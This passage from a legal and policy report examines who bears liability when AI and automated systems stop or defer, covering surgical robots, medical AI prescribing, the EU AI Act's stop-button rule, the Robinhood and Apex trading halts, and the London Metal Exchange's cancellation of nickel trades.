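Utah's prescribing pilots operate under "regulatory mitigation" agreements, which a 2024 state law created. Under these agreements, the state can reduce a company's fines or give it time to fix a breach before imposing a penalty. This relief concerns the state's own powers, so an agreement between Utah and Doctronic doesn't by itself stop a patient from suing if the AI defers a renewal and the patient runs out of medicine.

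Utah may go further. Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said the state was considering shared liability. Anderson also noted that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance, which suggests that the company expects it could be liable. Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be paid, whereas immunity would remove the patient's claim.

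Neither of two much-discussed bills in Congress is designed to reward stopping. H.R. 238, introduced in January 2025, would count an AI system as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill has no rule on who pays if the system makes a mistake or defers too late.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil claims over errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, used their product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish details of how the model works and give professionals clear information about its limits and known failures. They would remain liable for recklessness and deliberate misconduct.

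A developer could meet these conditions with a system that never defers, as long as it disclosed this. The bill might weaken the case for building in a pause, because good documentation would give the same protection at less cost. But a doctor who knew when a model tends to fail would be better able to take over from it.

### The doctors' request

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, called for state and federal laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA wants any hospital or insurer that requires doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for harmful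 errors.

Doctors have reason to worry about being left with the liability. In an Alabama wrongful-death case that Bettelheim mentions, the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Anderson told Tanner that in most US states, healthcare providers remain responsible when something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool.

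The AMA's proposal would help clinicians more with some stops than with others. If a robot halted without warning and the halt injured the patient, the surgeon could say that the product caused the injury. The product's role would be much less clear if the robot handed over properly and the surgeon then cut the wrong vessel, or if a radiologist misread a scan that a system had deferred. Deferral moves these errors from machines to people, and a law that covers only injuries caused by AI products might leave clinicians liable for them.

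The RISE Act would protect the developer when a doctor uses its product, while the AMA's proposal would protect the doctor. If Congress passed both without coordinating them, a patient might not have a good claim against either. The AMA's insurance requirement would not solve this, because an insurer pays only if the company it insures is liable.

### Europe's stop button

The EU's AI Act requires a way to stop certain systems but gives nobody immunity for stopping them. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

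Article 14 is about a person stopping the machine. A robot with a working stop button could meet this part of the article even if it had no confidence threshold and never called for help. The provider also has to work out what a safe state is, and this changes during surgery.

A provider that breaks its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the cap is lower for small companies). An injured patient can still sue a provider that complies, including under EU product liability law.

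As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses on its high-risk list, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. For AI in products that need outside safety checks, including many medical devices, the start date was 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind the maker of an AI surgical robot. Share trading is not on the high-risk list, but financial rules require trading firms to have a shutdown function.

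### What the protections have in common

| Rule | Time limit | Notice | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US brokers (Rule 2165) | 55 business days | Two business days | Breach of three FINRA rules | Lawsuits, unless state law bars them |
| US mutual funds (H.R. 2478, a bill) | 25 business days | To a trusted contact, if the fund extends the hold | Breach of the seven-day deadline | Other claims by the investor |
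| Australian scam law | 28 days | None set by the safe harbour | Civil claims over the disruption | Claims over disproportionate holds or failure to act |
| UK payment delays | Fourth business day after the order | Next business day | Breach of the next-day deadline | Interest and charges; possibly other losses |
| EU market makers | While the circumstances last | Exchange announces market-wide events | Breach of the duty to quote | Liability under other rules |
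| US devices with premarket approval | None | None | State claims that demand a different design or warning | Claims that the device broke federal requirements; claims against clinicians |

The four rules on suspicious payments have the most in common. Each requires reasonable grounds for suspicion and sets a deadline for ending the hold. Most also require the firm to act after it stops a payment, such as by notifying someone, investigating or reversing the hold. A firm that stopped a payment for a good reason and then did nothing could lose its protection.

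The kind of log Goukassian proposes would meet only some of Rule 2165's conditions. Brokers that use the rule must keep records of the request, the reason for the hold, the person who authorised it, the notices, the review and the grounds for any extension. Software could record most of this automatically, but someone still has to carry out the review and contact the customer.

Lawmakers can also protect these holds because a bank can usually undo a mistaken one by releasing the money after 15 days and paying any interest. A surgeon can't undo a patient's blood loss during a handover, so a safe harbour for surgical robots would need conditions that work within seconds, such as having a trained surgeon ready to take the controls.

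## How would a court judge a stop that injured a patient?

A court would judge the surgeon, the hospital and the maker separately. The surgeon may have taken over too slowly, the hospital may have trained its staff badly, and the maker may have designed a dangerous handover. The patient would also have to prove that at least one of these faults caused the injury, which the patient in the closest American case couldn't do.

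### An invented case

Suppose a robot in an American hospital is freeing a patient's gallbladder while a surgeon supervises from the console. The robot is set to stop if its confidence falls below 80%. When its confidence drops to 74%, it freezes with one instrument still pulling on tissue, and the screen displays a message for the surgeon to take control.

At about the same moment, an artery starts bleeding at 300 millilitres a minute. The surgeon needs 90 seconds to take control and another three and a half minutes to clip the artery. The patient loses 1.5 litres of blood and suffers lasting kidney damage.

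The robot's log records when it stopped and why, but not what damaged the artery. The robot may have cut the artery, then stopped moments later because blood on the camera lowered its confidence. The patient's breathing may have pulled the tissue against the stationary instrument after the robot stopped. Or the artery may have been so fragile that it would have torn no matter who operated.

### The surgeon

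The patient would sue the surgeon for negligence, normally with another surgeon as an expert witness. If the experts agree that a competent supervisor would have taken control in 30 seconds, a surgeon who took 90 because of a phone call would probably lose on this point. If most surgeons need 90 seconds because the screen shows so little, the patient has a weak claim against the surgeon and a stronger one against the maker.

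The surgeon's choice of patient can matter as much as the speed of the takeover. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), a Washington Supreme Court case, the surgeon Scott Bildsten had removed two prostates with a da Vinci robot under supervision. For his first unsupervised case he chose Fred Taylor, who had a body mass index of 39 and had already had three lower abdominal operations. Intuitive had advised surgeons to choose patients with an index below 30 and no previous lower abdominal surgery. It also advised tilting patients steeply head-down, but Bildsten didn't do this because of Taylor's weight.

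Taylor's rectum tore during the operation. Bildsten switched to open surgery, but Taylor suffered lung and kidney failure, could no longer walk unaided, and died about four years later. The doctors and the hospital settled before trial. The court later wrote that the evidence showed Bildsten had been negligent "despite being given very specific warnings".

A surgeon who used the hypothetical robot on a patient its manual excluded would have a similar problem. Starting the operation with the robot would be the careless decision, even if the surgeon then took over quickly.

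### The hospital

A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example by letting an unprepared surgeon use a surgical robot. In Taylor's case, the hospital allowed surgeons to operate alone with the robot after two supervised procedures. Two other Washington hospitals required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons didn't become confident with the robot until they had done 150 to 250 procedures.

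For the invented robot, the hospital should be able to show that the surgeon had practised taking over. Suppose the hospital had found in its own drills that surgeons took 90 seconds to take over, and that an hour of training cut this to 30. If it had skipped the training to save money, the patient's lawyer would have a strong argument. The hospital would have a better defence if it had trained everyone and this surgeon had ignored the training.

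### What the maker told them

In many US states, the maker of a medical device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who knows both the patient and the product. Lawyers call this the learned intermediary doctrine. Intuitive relied on it in Taylor's case, and the jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning Bildsten.

The Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge hadn't told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot. A hospital needs to know a robot's risks to decide which surgeons may use it. The court compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft manual as much as its pilots do. It also held that strict liability applied, so the jury should consider whether the warnings were adequate, not whether Intuitive had been careful.

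Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive had to warn the hospital, but she dissented because she thought the company owed that duty to the hospital, so Taylor's widow couldn't sue over it. The law firm Morrison Foerster called the ruling an outlier that courts in other states were unlikely to follow. The firm may well prove right, but it wrote from the manufacturers' side.

A warning in the invented robot's manual that it "may stop at any time" would probably be too vague. If the manufacturer had warned that the arms stay rigid after a stop and that surgeons in tests took 90 seconds to gain control, the hospital could have kept a second surgeon beside the patient. But if a better warning wouldn't have changed what the hospital did, the poor warning didn't cause the injury.

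The maker could also argue that the surgeon's carelessness was a superseding cause, an event that breaks the link between the maker's fault and the injury. The Washington court let the jury consider this defence because Bildsten had ignored the warnings he did receive. The defence would be harder for the maker of the hypothetical robot, because a slow reaction by a surgeon who has only been watching is easy to foresee.

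### Whether a safer handover was possible

If a bad sensor caused the stop, the patient could claim a manufacturing defect. Otherwise, the claim would be about the robot's design. In many states, the patient would have to show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. (If the FDA had given the robot premarket approval, federal law would probably bar this claim.)

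The obvious alternative to an abrupt stop is a slower handover. Suppose the log shows that, 40 seconds before the robot stopped, its confidence fell below 90%. An alert at that point would have given the surgeon 40 seconds to prepare. The robot could also have eased its pull on the tissue before stopping.

The court would also have to consider the costs of this design. Suppose that in 10,000 operations the early alert would go off needlessly 5,000 times, each time wasting $100 of surgeons' time, and would prevent four injuries costing $300,000 each. The alert would cost $500,000 and save $1.2 million, so leaving it out would be hard to defend. The maker might reply that surgeons would learn to ignore an alert that was usually wrong. If it then prevented only one injury, it would save $300,000, which is less than it would cost.

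A slower handover can also create a new danger, because a robot that kept cutting while it waited for the surgeon might injure something else. The patient's expert would therefore need to specify what the robot should do during the wait, and ideally test that behavior. Another company's robot that already handed over this way would be useful evidence.

### How much of the injury came from the stop

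Even if the surgeon and the maker were both at fault, the patient would have to show that the kidney damage would probably not have happened without the fault. The times in the invented case give these results:

| | Time bleeding | Blood lost |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 5 min | 1.5 litres |
| Surgeon takes control in 30 seconds | 4 min | 1.2 litres |
| Robot gives a 40-second alert | 4 min 20 s | 1.3 litres |
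| Both | 3 min 30 s | 1.05 litres |

If a kidney specialist testified that this patient could have lost up to 1.25 litres without harm, the surgeon's delay caused the injury. The missing alert did not cause it, because the patient would have lost 1.3 litres even with the alert. If the limit was one litre, the two faults did not cause the damage, either separately or together. Real experts could rarely be this exact, so much of the trial would probably be about where the limit was.

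### Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital

In June 2005 Roland Mracek had his prostate removed at Bryn Mawr Hospital in Pennsylvania because of cancer. His surgeon, David McGinnis, had told him that using a da Vinci robot would minimise the risk of erectile dysfunction.

According to the trial court's ruling in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2009), the robot displayed error messages partway through the operation. The team restarted it and made some progress, but the errors returned. They detached it from the patient, restarted it again and phoned technical support, and Intuitive's local representative came in to help. One arm seemed faulty, so they moved another into its place, but that worked only for a while.

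McGinnis then tried to use the robot just to hold the camera, but the team couldn't move the camera arm even by hand. He gave up on the robot at about 10:45. By about 11:30 he had laparoscopic equipment running, and he used it to finish the operation.

A week later, Mracek returned to hospital with heavy blood loss in his urine. He also had erectile dysfunction, which he had not had before the surgery, and lasting pain. He sued the hospital and Intuitive but dropped the hospital from the case early on.

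Intuitive asked for summary judgment, which ends a case before trial if the evidence couldn't support a verdict for the other side. Mracek had no expert report. He argued that any juror could see a robot was defective if it kept showing errors and then stopped working.

The judge disagreed, relying on two earlier cases. In one, jurors could see for themselves that a chicken-cutting machine with exposed blades needed a guard. In the other, they couldn't judge the design of a truck's bumper without an expert. The judge thought a surgical robot was more complex than a bumper.

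Mracek's evidence on causation was even weaker. McGinnis's report described the robot's failure but didn't link it to the injuries. Mracek's urologist recorded the erectile dysfunction without giving a cause, and called the surgery "very successful". Prostate removal often causes erectile dysfunction even when nothing goes wrong, and Mracek had no evidence that he would have avoided it if the robot had kept working.

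On appeal, Mracek pursued only his claim under Pennsylvania's malfunction theory, which lets an injured person prove a defect indirectly by showing that the product malfunctioned and ruling out misuse and other reasonable causes. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010), the Third Circuit upheld the judgment for Intuitive. The court didn't decide whether he needed an expert report, because he had no evidence from which a jury could infer that the malfunction caused his injuries. Its opinion is not precedential, so it doesn't bind later courts.

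Intuitive won because Mracek did not offer enough evidence. Neither court held that the robot was right to stop, or that a maker avoids liability when a surgeon finishes the operation another way. A jury might have heard the case if an expert had testified that a defect stopped the robot and that the 45-minute delay probably damaged Mracek's nerves.

The patient in the invented case would have better evidence of causation, because the bleeding began at about the time of the stop and the log records the exact times. But the maker could still argue that the artery was already cut or unusually fragile, or deny that a planned stop was a malfunction. The patient would therefore be wise to hire both a robot expert and a kidney expert.

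### Da Vinci claims that went further

Another patient's family overcame an early challenge to their lawsuit in a Florida federal court. Law360's *Sultzer v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2024) reports that a widower sued Intuitive, alleging that electricity from a da Vinci surgical robot had burned his wife's small intestine and led to her death. She was having surgery for colon cancer in September 2021 and died five months later, according to Capozzola and Terrence in *Important Lessons for Medical Providers from Case Against Surgical Device Manufacturer*. Her estate alleged that poor insulation on the robot's electrically powered scissors caused the burn.

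Intuitive asked the court to dismiss the case. In July 2024 the judge dismissed a strict liability claim over warnings. That claim depended on Intuitive's alleged failure to report problems to the FDA, and only the government can enforce that duty. The judge allowed the manufacturing defect claim and most of the negligence claim to continue. The parties then settled on confidential terms.

This ruling is consistent with *Mracek*. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the patient's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Mracek lost at summary judgment, when he needed evidence, while the estate settled before it had to produce any.

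A da Vinci surgical robot burned Candy Trump during a hysterectomy, and part of her lawsuit survived summary judgment. In *Trump v. Intuitive Surgical Inc* (2020), the Northern District of California granted Intuitive's request only in part, after the company's challenge to her expert witnesses had failed. Her manufacturing, design and warning claims survived, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2020). Other burn claims have failed at the same stage, including the one in *Pierre v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (FindLaw).

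A burn is easier to connect to a robot than an injury that happens after the robot stops moving. In the burn cases, the patients said that electricity from the instrument had injured them directly. After a stop, the injury may also depend on how the surgeon responded, so the maker can blame the surgeon.

### When the licence leaves decisions to the doctor

A maker might try to avoid liability with a contract that makes the doctor responsible for every decision. The Alabama Supreme Court dealt with such a contract in 2023 in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* (available on Justia).

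Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic in August 2015 because his father had died of a heart defect. The clinic used a screening programme licensed from a company called HeartWise. Staff did the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result normal or abnormal. The software labelled Sampson's heart ultrasound normal. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself before Sampson died.

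According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner gave him a clean bill of health in September. He collapsed and died 17 days later. An autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited heart condition.

His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. Under the licence, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court used this and other terms to determine each party's responsibilities. HeartWise had to enter the measurements correctly and use accurate screening rules, while the doctors had to interpret scans, make diagnoses and refer patients to specialists.

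Alicia Sampson's negligence case against HeartWise failed because it mostly concerned the doctors' tasks. The court also ruled against her because she had not alleged, and had no evidence, that HeartWise entered data wrongly or used inaccurate rules. It also cited her own cardiologist, who said the programme suited people in their 50s and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29.

HeartWise, the developer, escaped only the negligence allegations, although Bettelheim described it as having escaped liability. The court revived a fraud allegation based on the company's website, because a jury could find that Joshua Sampson had relied on the site when he chose the clinic. The court also sent the negligence allegations against the clinic and its doctors back to the trial court, but for a procedural reason. The doctors had never asked for summary judgment on those allegations, so the ruling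 doesn't mean that the doctors were at fault.

In the invented case, a similar licence could help the maker if the surgeon clipped the wrong vessel after taking over. It would help less if the injury came from the confidence threshold or the way the arms froze, because the maker chose those. If the maker had advertised that its robot "always stops safely", the patient might also have a claim over the advertising.

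### Blaming the robot

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A robot's maker therefore can't argue that nobody was at fault because the robot stopped by itself. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* lists the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

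The law removes one excuse but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. In the invented case, the maker could still argue that the stop didn't cause the kidney damage, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the surgeon was partly to blame. The patient would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

### Europe's new product liability rules

Patients in the European Union will soon find it easier to claim against the maker. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products first marketed or put into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Rules from 1985 still cover older products, so two patients injured by similar robots in 2027 could have different rights.

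The new directive treats software as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If another company supplied the software that controls when the robot stops, that company could be liable too.

The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

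- If the patient's claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's log and test results. If the maker doesn't, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the patient shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
- Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
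- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The maker can rebut each of these presumptions. The disclosure rule is also narrower than Goukassian's proposal to presume negligence whenever a log is missing. It applies when the maker has evidence and fails to disclose it, so it does not apply if the robot never kept a log.

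These rules might have helped Mracek prove a defect, because a robot that repeatedly fails and can't be restarted looks like an obvious malfunction. He could still have lost on causation, since prostate surgery can cause erectile dysfunction without any defect. The patient in the invented case might find causation easier to prove and a defect harder, because bleeding is a typical result of a bad handover, but a stop at low confidence may not look like a malfunction.

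The directive also limits the maker's ability to blame the surgeon. If a defective handover and a slow surgeon both caused the injury, the maker owes the patient full compensation but may be able to recover part of it from the surgeon under national law. A licence that leaves decisions to doctors can't limit what the maker owes the patient. The maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove it.

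### If the robot had not stopped

Suppose the hypothetical robot has no confidence threshold. It keeps cutting at 74% confidence and severs the artery. The patient claims the robot should have stopped, and the maker replies that no other company's robot would have stopped either.

An American court might not accept that reply. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats towing coal barges along the US coast sailed into a storm, and the barges sank. Working radios would have warned the crews of the storm, but most tug owners didn't supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but the court makes the final decision.

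The argument is harder to make for surgical robots. A radio was cheap and could hardly make a voyage more dangerous, but stopping a robot mid-operation can injure the patient. The patient would need to show that stopping and handing over at that moment would probably have done less harm than carrying on. That would be easiest to show for a stop just before the cut, while nothing was bleeding.

Industry custom usually protects doctors more than manufacturers, because many states judge doctors by the normal practice of their profession. One exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for not giving a young woman a simple glaucoma test, even though doctors didn't routinely test patients under 40. A surgeon who saw the robot heading for the artery and didn't press the stop button would have a much weaker defense, since few experts would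 call that normal practice.

Failing to abstain can also be a fault in a system. HeartWise's software could have rejected Joshua Sampson as too young for its screening programme and directed the clinic to refer him to a cardiologist. His widow's complaint did not allege that the programme was negligently designed, so the Alabama ruling does not prevent another patient from making that argument with better evidence.

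In Europe, courts could soon have to presume that a surgical robot without a stop button is defective. The new directive requires this presumption when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The AI Act's rule on stop buttons could count as such a rule once it applies to surgical robots. But it doesn't require a confidence threshold, so if the robot had a working button, the patient would have to prove in some other way that the robot should have stopped by itself.

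## How would a court or regulator judge a stop that cost investors money?

Investors who lose money because a firm stopped trading have a much harder case than injured patients do. In the best-known American lawsuits, brokers that blocked their customers' purchases won without having to show that they had acted carefully. Regulators have fined firms for failing to stop.

### Why courts treat lost money differently

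A patient can sue the maker of a surgical robot for negligence without having dealt with the company, but an investor who has lost only money usually can't sue a system's maker this way. The economic loss rule, which varies between states and has exceptions, bars negligence claims for financial loss without bodily injury or property damage.

One reason is that people who do business together can agree in advance who will bear a loss. If a customer agrees to a trading app's terms, which let the broker refuse orders, a negligence claim would let the customer escape those terms afterwards.

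The number of possible claims also matters. A bad handover in an operating theatre injures one patient, but a broker that blocks purchases of a company's shares can affect many investors. If the share price then falls by $10, investors who own 50 million of those shares lose $500 million in total, and most of them may never have used that broker.

Unlike injuries to patients, financial losses also tend to benefit someone else. An investor who can't sell at $50 loses $10 a share if the price then drops to $40, but whoever would have bought the shares avoids the same loss.

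### Robinhood and the meme stocks

In January 2021, many small investors bought "meme stocks", which were shares in companies popular on social media, such as the video-game retailer GameStop. Some hoped for a short squeeze, in which investors who have bet on a price fall must buy the shares to limit their losses, pushing the price up further. GameStop's closing price rose more than 700% between 21 and 27 January.

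The Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *In re January 2021 Short Squeeze Trading Litigation* (2023) explains why this boom caused trouble for Robinhood. American share trades then took two days to complete, so a clearing house, which guarantees trades, made brokers deposit their own money in case customers didn't pay. The deposit grew with trading volume and the size of the price swings.

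Just after 5 a.m. on 28 January, Robinhood learned that it had to deposit more than $3 billion extra by 10 a.m. Its entire requirement had been $282 million the previous morning. The clearing house soon reduced the shortfall to about $734 million, but Robinhood's clearing company still had to borrow from its parent. That day Robinhood stopped customers from buying the meme stocks but let them sell. It kept limits in place over the following week.

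Robinhood stopped because of a demand for money, not because a model had low confidence. But its reason for stopping made little difference to the result, so the ruling is still a useful guide to what would happen if a broker's program refused orders because it was unsure.

The first customer sued Robinhood in less than 24 hours. In the combined lawsuit, customers argued that they had missed further price rises and that the restriction had pushed down the value of shares they already owned. The trial court dismissed every claim before hearing any evidence, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the dismissal, so neither court examined whether Robinhood had managed its deposits sensibly.

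The court decided most of the case on the basis of the customer agreement, in which every customer had accepted that Robinhood could restrict their trading "at any time, in its sole discretion and without prior notice".

The customers first argued that Robinhood was their agent and had to put their interests before its own. An agent owes this loyalty only in the tasks it has agreed to perform. Robinhood had agreed to carry out the orders it accepted, and had kept the right to refuse others.

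The contract claims failed for a similar reason. Robinhood had never expressly promised to execute every order, so the customers relied on implied duties of good faith and care. California courts won't use an implied duty to cancel an express right unless the contract would otherwise promise the customer nothing. This contract gave customers other things of value, such as cash management services and financial education tools. The clause also let Robinhood decide whether to accept an order at all, so the customers' argument that good faith governs how a firm uses its discretion failed too.

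The customers' negligence claim was subject to the economic loss rule. California makes an exception for some professional services, where clients depend on expert judgement they can't check. Robinhood only executed or declined orders, so it gave no such judgement. Another exception covers conduct that is both intentional and intended to harm, but the customers had no specific facts to show that Robinhood's conduct was either.

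Florida law uses different terms but gave the same result. The customers pointed to FINRA's rules, but a broker that breaks a regulator's rule doesn't automatically owe its customers damages. They also argued that Robinhood had created a foreseeable risk. Florida's highest court had once allowed fishermen to bring a similar claim for purely financial losses after a spill at a fertiliser plant. The Eleventh Circuit treated that case as different because it involved damage to physical property.

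The plaintiffs also brought negligence claims on behalf of everyone in the country who had sold meme stocks during the period, including people who had never used Robinhood. The court rejected these claims even more firmly, because accepting them would make a broker liable to every shareholder whenever one of its decisions lowered a share price.

Other investors in the same litigation brought antitrust claims. They alleged that Robinhood had blocked purchases to protect Citadel, a trading firm that had bet against the shares and had supplied 34% of Robinhood's revenue in 2020. In June 2024 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of these claims because the investors hadn't plausibly alleged an unreasonable restraint of trade. The court didn't decide whether the two firms had made a deal. At least eight other large brokers restricted purchases of some of the same shares that day, which suggests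 that industry-wide pressure was at least part of the reason.

### A stop based on a mistake

Apex Clearing processed trades for other brokers' customers. According to the investors who sued it, Apex received an unconfirmed report at 9:30 a.m. on 28 January that it would need a much larger deposit. It didn't check the figure with the clearing house. At about 11:30 it blocked purchases of GameStop and two other shares.

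At 11:47 a.m. the clearing house phoned to say that the deposit was lower and that Apex could afford it. Apex kept the block in place until 2:55 p.m. and did not have to pay an extra deposit that day.

This case is closer than Robinhood's to a machine that stops when unsure. A bad number triggered the stop, much as a faulty sensor might halt a surgical robot, and the stop continued for three hours after someone corrected the number. Those three hours would be hard to defend under Learned Hand's test, because the block was costing customers money and no longer protected Apex from the deposit it had feared.

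The Eleventh Circuit ruled for Apex anyway in October 2024. It applied New York law, under which a broker's duty to carry out a trade starts when it accepts the order. Apex had accepted no purchase orders during the block, and its customer agreement let it refuse them "at any time and for any reason". Clearing brokers also generally owe investors no duties, except in cases such as fraud or taking control of another broker's business.

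New York law gives customers limited protection even after a broker has accepted their orders. In *de Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns* (2002), an earlier case described in the Apex ruling, a jury found a broker negligent for failing to advise a customer to close his position. The appeals court reversed the verdict because a broker that only executes orders has specific duties but no general duty to look after the customer's investments. The Apex opinion is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts, but a broker with a similar contract would cite it.

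### When customers might win

How a program stops could matter more than why it stops. Under New York law, a broker can refuse an order if it makes the refusal clear at the time. But if a program accepts an order and then holds it for a person to review without telling the customer, the broker has already taken on a duty to execute it.

For example, a customer might place an order to sell 1,000 shares at 10 a.m., when the price is $50. The program accepts the order, becomes unsure and waits for a trader, who approves it at 11 a.m., when the price is $45. The customer has lost $5,000 and has a reasonable claim, unless the contract also allows delays after acceptance. An immediate refusal would have been safer for the broker and let the customer try elsewhere. One of the investors in the antitrust case opened an account with another broker and bought a restricted share the same day, though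 two others couldn't get an account in time.

An adviser that manages a customer's money would also find it harder to use Robinhood's defence. Robinhood's agreement said that it gave no advice and made no trades on its own initiative. A robo-adviser like Betterment, which suspended trading after the Brexit vote, has agreed to make investment decisions for its customers, so its duty of loyalty is more likely to cover a decision to stop trading. US federal law also treats investment advisers as fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. The firm could still defend a pause that it had disclosed beforehand and that was meant to save its clients money.

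An ordinary broker can take on extra duties by giving advice. In the Robinhood ruling, the Eleventh Circuit mentioned a Florida case, *Ward v. Atlantic Security Bank*, in which a broker phoned a client and urged him to cancel an order. The Florida court found that this broker had wider duties than usual. If an app's AI urged a customer not to sell and then delayed the sale, the customer could make a similar argument against the company.

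Customers would have a better case if they could prove a bad motive. Robinhood's customers hinted that the company had wanted to protect the trading firms that paid it, but they offered no specific facts. An internal message confirming that motive might have helped them overcome California's economic loss rule. Evidence that a broker had blocked its customers from selling a share so that it could sell its own holding first might also do so.

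It is harder to predict how a court would judge an outage. A clause that lets a broker refuse orders "in its discretion" doesn't fit a system crash, because nobody has decided to refuse anything. The economic loss rule would still be an obstacle to customers, and many contracts separately exclude liability for breakdowns. The customers' best argument might be that the broker broke an express promise, such as one to keep its service available. The Eleventh Circuit left open whether a refusal to trade could break such a promise. It also assumed that Robinhood's agreement was enforceable because the customers hadn't argued otherwise, so other customers could still challenge it.

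### The London nickel market

The London Metal Exchange (LME) went further than any of these brokers in March 2022, when it cancelled trades that investors had already made. The price of nickel had been rising since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 7 March it rose by 69%, and in the early hours of the next day it doubled again. The Court of Appeal's *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024) gives this timeline:

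| Time on 8 March | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 04:49 | About $60,000 | Staff suspend the exchange's "price bands" |
| 05:50 | Still rising | The chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, concludes that the market is disorderly |
| 06:08 | $101,365 | The price peaks |
| 08:15 | Above $80,000 | The LME suspends nickel trading |
| 12:05 | No trading | The LME cancels every nickel trade made since midnight |

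If the trades had stood, the LME's clearing house would have demanded another $19.75 billion from its members. Staff expected at least five members to default. The clearing house would then have had to buy nickel to close those members' positions, pushing the price higher and causing more defaults. The LME therefore cancelled trades worth an estimated $12 billion, according to Fountain Court's *Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of claims for nickel trading losses* (2024).

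Elliott, an investment firm that had sold nickel at the high prices, said the cancellation cost it $456 million in profits. Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued and lost in 2023. Elliott appealed and lost again in October 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2025, according to the LME.

The case gives some support to stopping when unsure. Chamberlain didn't know what had caused the price rise, which investigators later attributed to a short squeeze on several traders, including Tsingshan. Elliott argued that Chamberlain should have investigated before acting. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because he had seen an extreme price rise with no economic or political explanation and had no time to find out more. However, he was confident that the market was disorderly and unsure only about the reason. The argument would be weaker for a program that stopped because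 it was unsure whether anything was wrong.

The LME also had legal protection that a bank or broker lacks. British law requires exchanges to be able to halt trading after a large price move and, in exceptional cases, to cancel trades. Under section 291 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, an exchange doesn't owe damages for its actions as a regulator unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights. Elliott didn't allege bad faith, so its claim for damages depended on the human right to property. The court held that the LME hadn't interfered with this right, because Elliott had traded under rules that allowed cancellation.

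Section 291 is a safe harbour for the exchange's regulatory work, so a bank couldn't use it to excuse a pause in its own trading program.

Jane Street objected that traders need confidence that an exchange will respect trades made in good faith (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). This concern is serious because someone who sells during a wild price rise helps to bring the price down, and will be less willing to sell if the exchange might cancel the sale. A halt that cancels no trades doesn't have this drawback. Elliott didn't challenge the suspension separately from the judgement that the market was disorderly.

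In March 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the LME £9.2 million for what had happened before the halt. It was the FCA's first penalty against a British investment exchange. According to the FCA, only fairly junior operations staff were on duty between 1 a.m. and 7 a.m. Their training had covered mistaken orders and runaway algorithms but no other causes of disorder. They didn't alert senior managers as the price soared, and they switched off the price bands, which reject unusually priced orders until the trader confirms them.

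The FCA found that these failures let the price rise much faster than it otherwise could have. According to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025), the LME replied that the FCA hadn't found that the controls could have prevented the disorder. The LME's point is fair, since traders could get past the bands by confirming their orders. The LME has since introduced a firmer limit, which stops the price from moving more than 15% from the previous day's close.

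### Penalties for failing to stop

Two trading firms have paid penalties after their systems let through orders that they should have blocked.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
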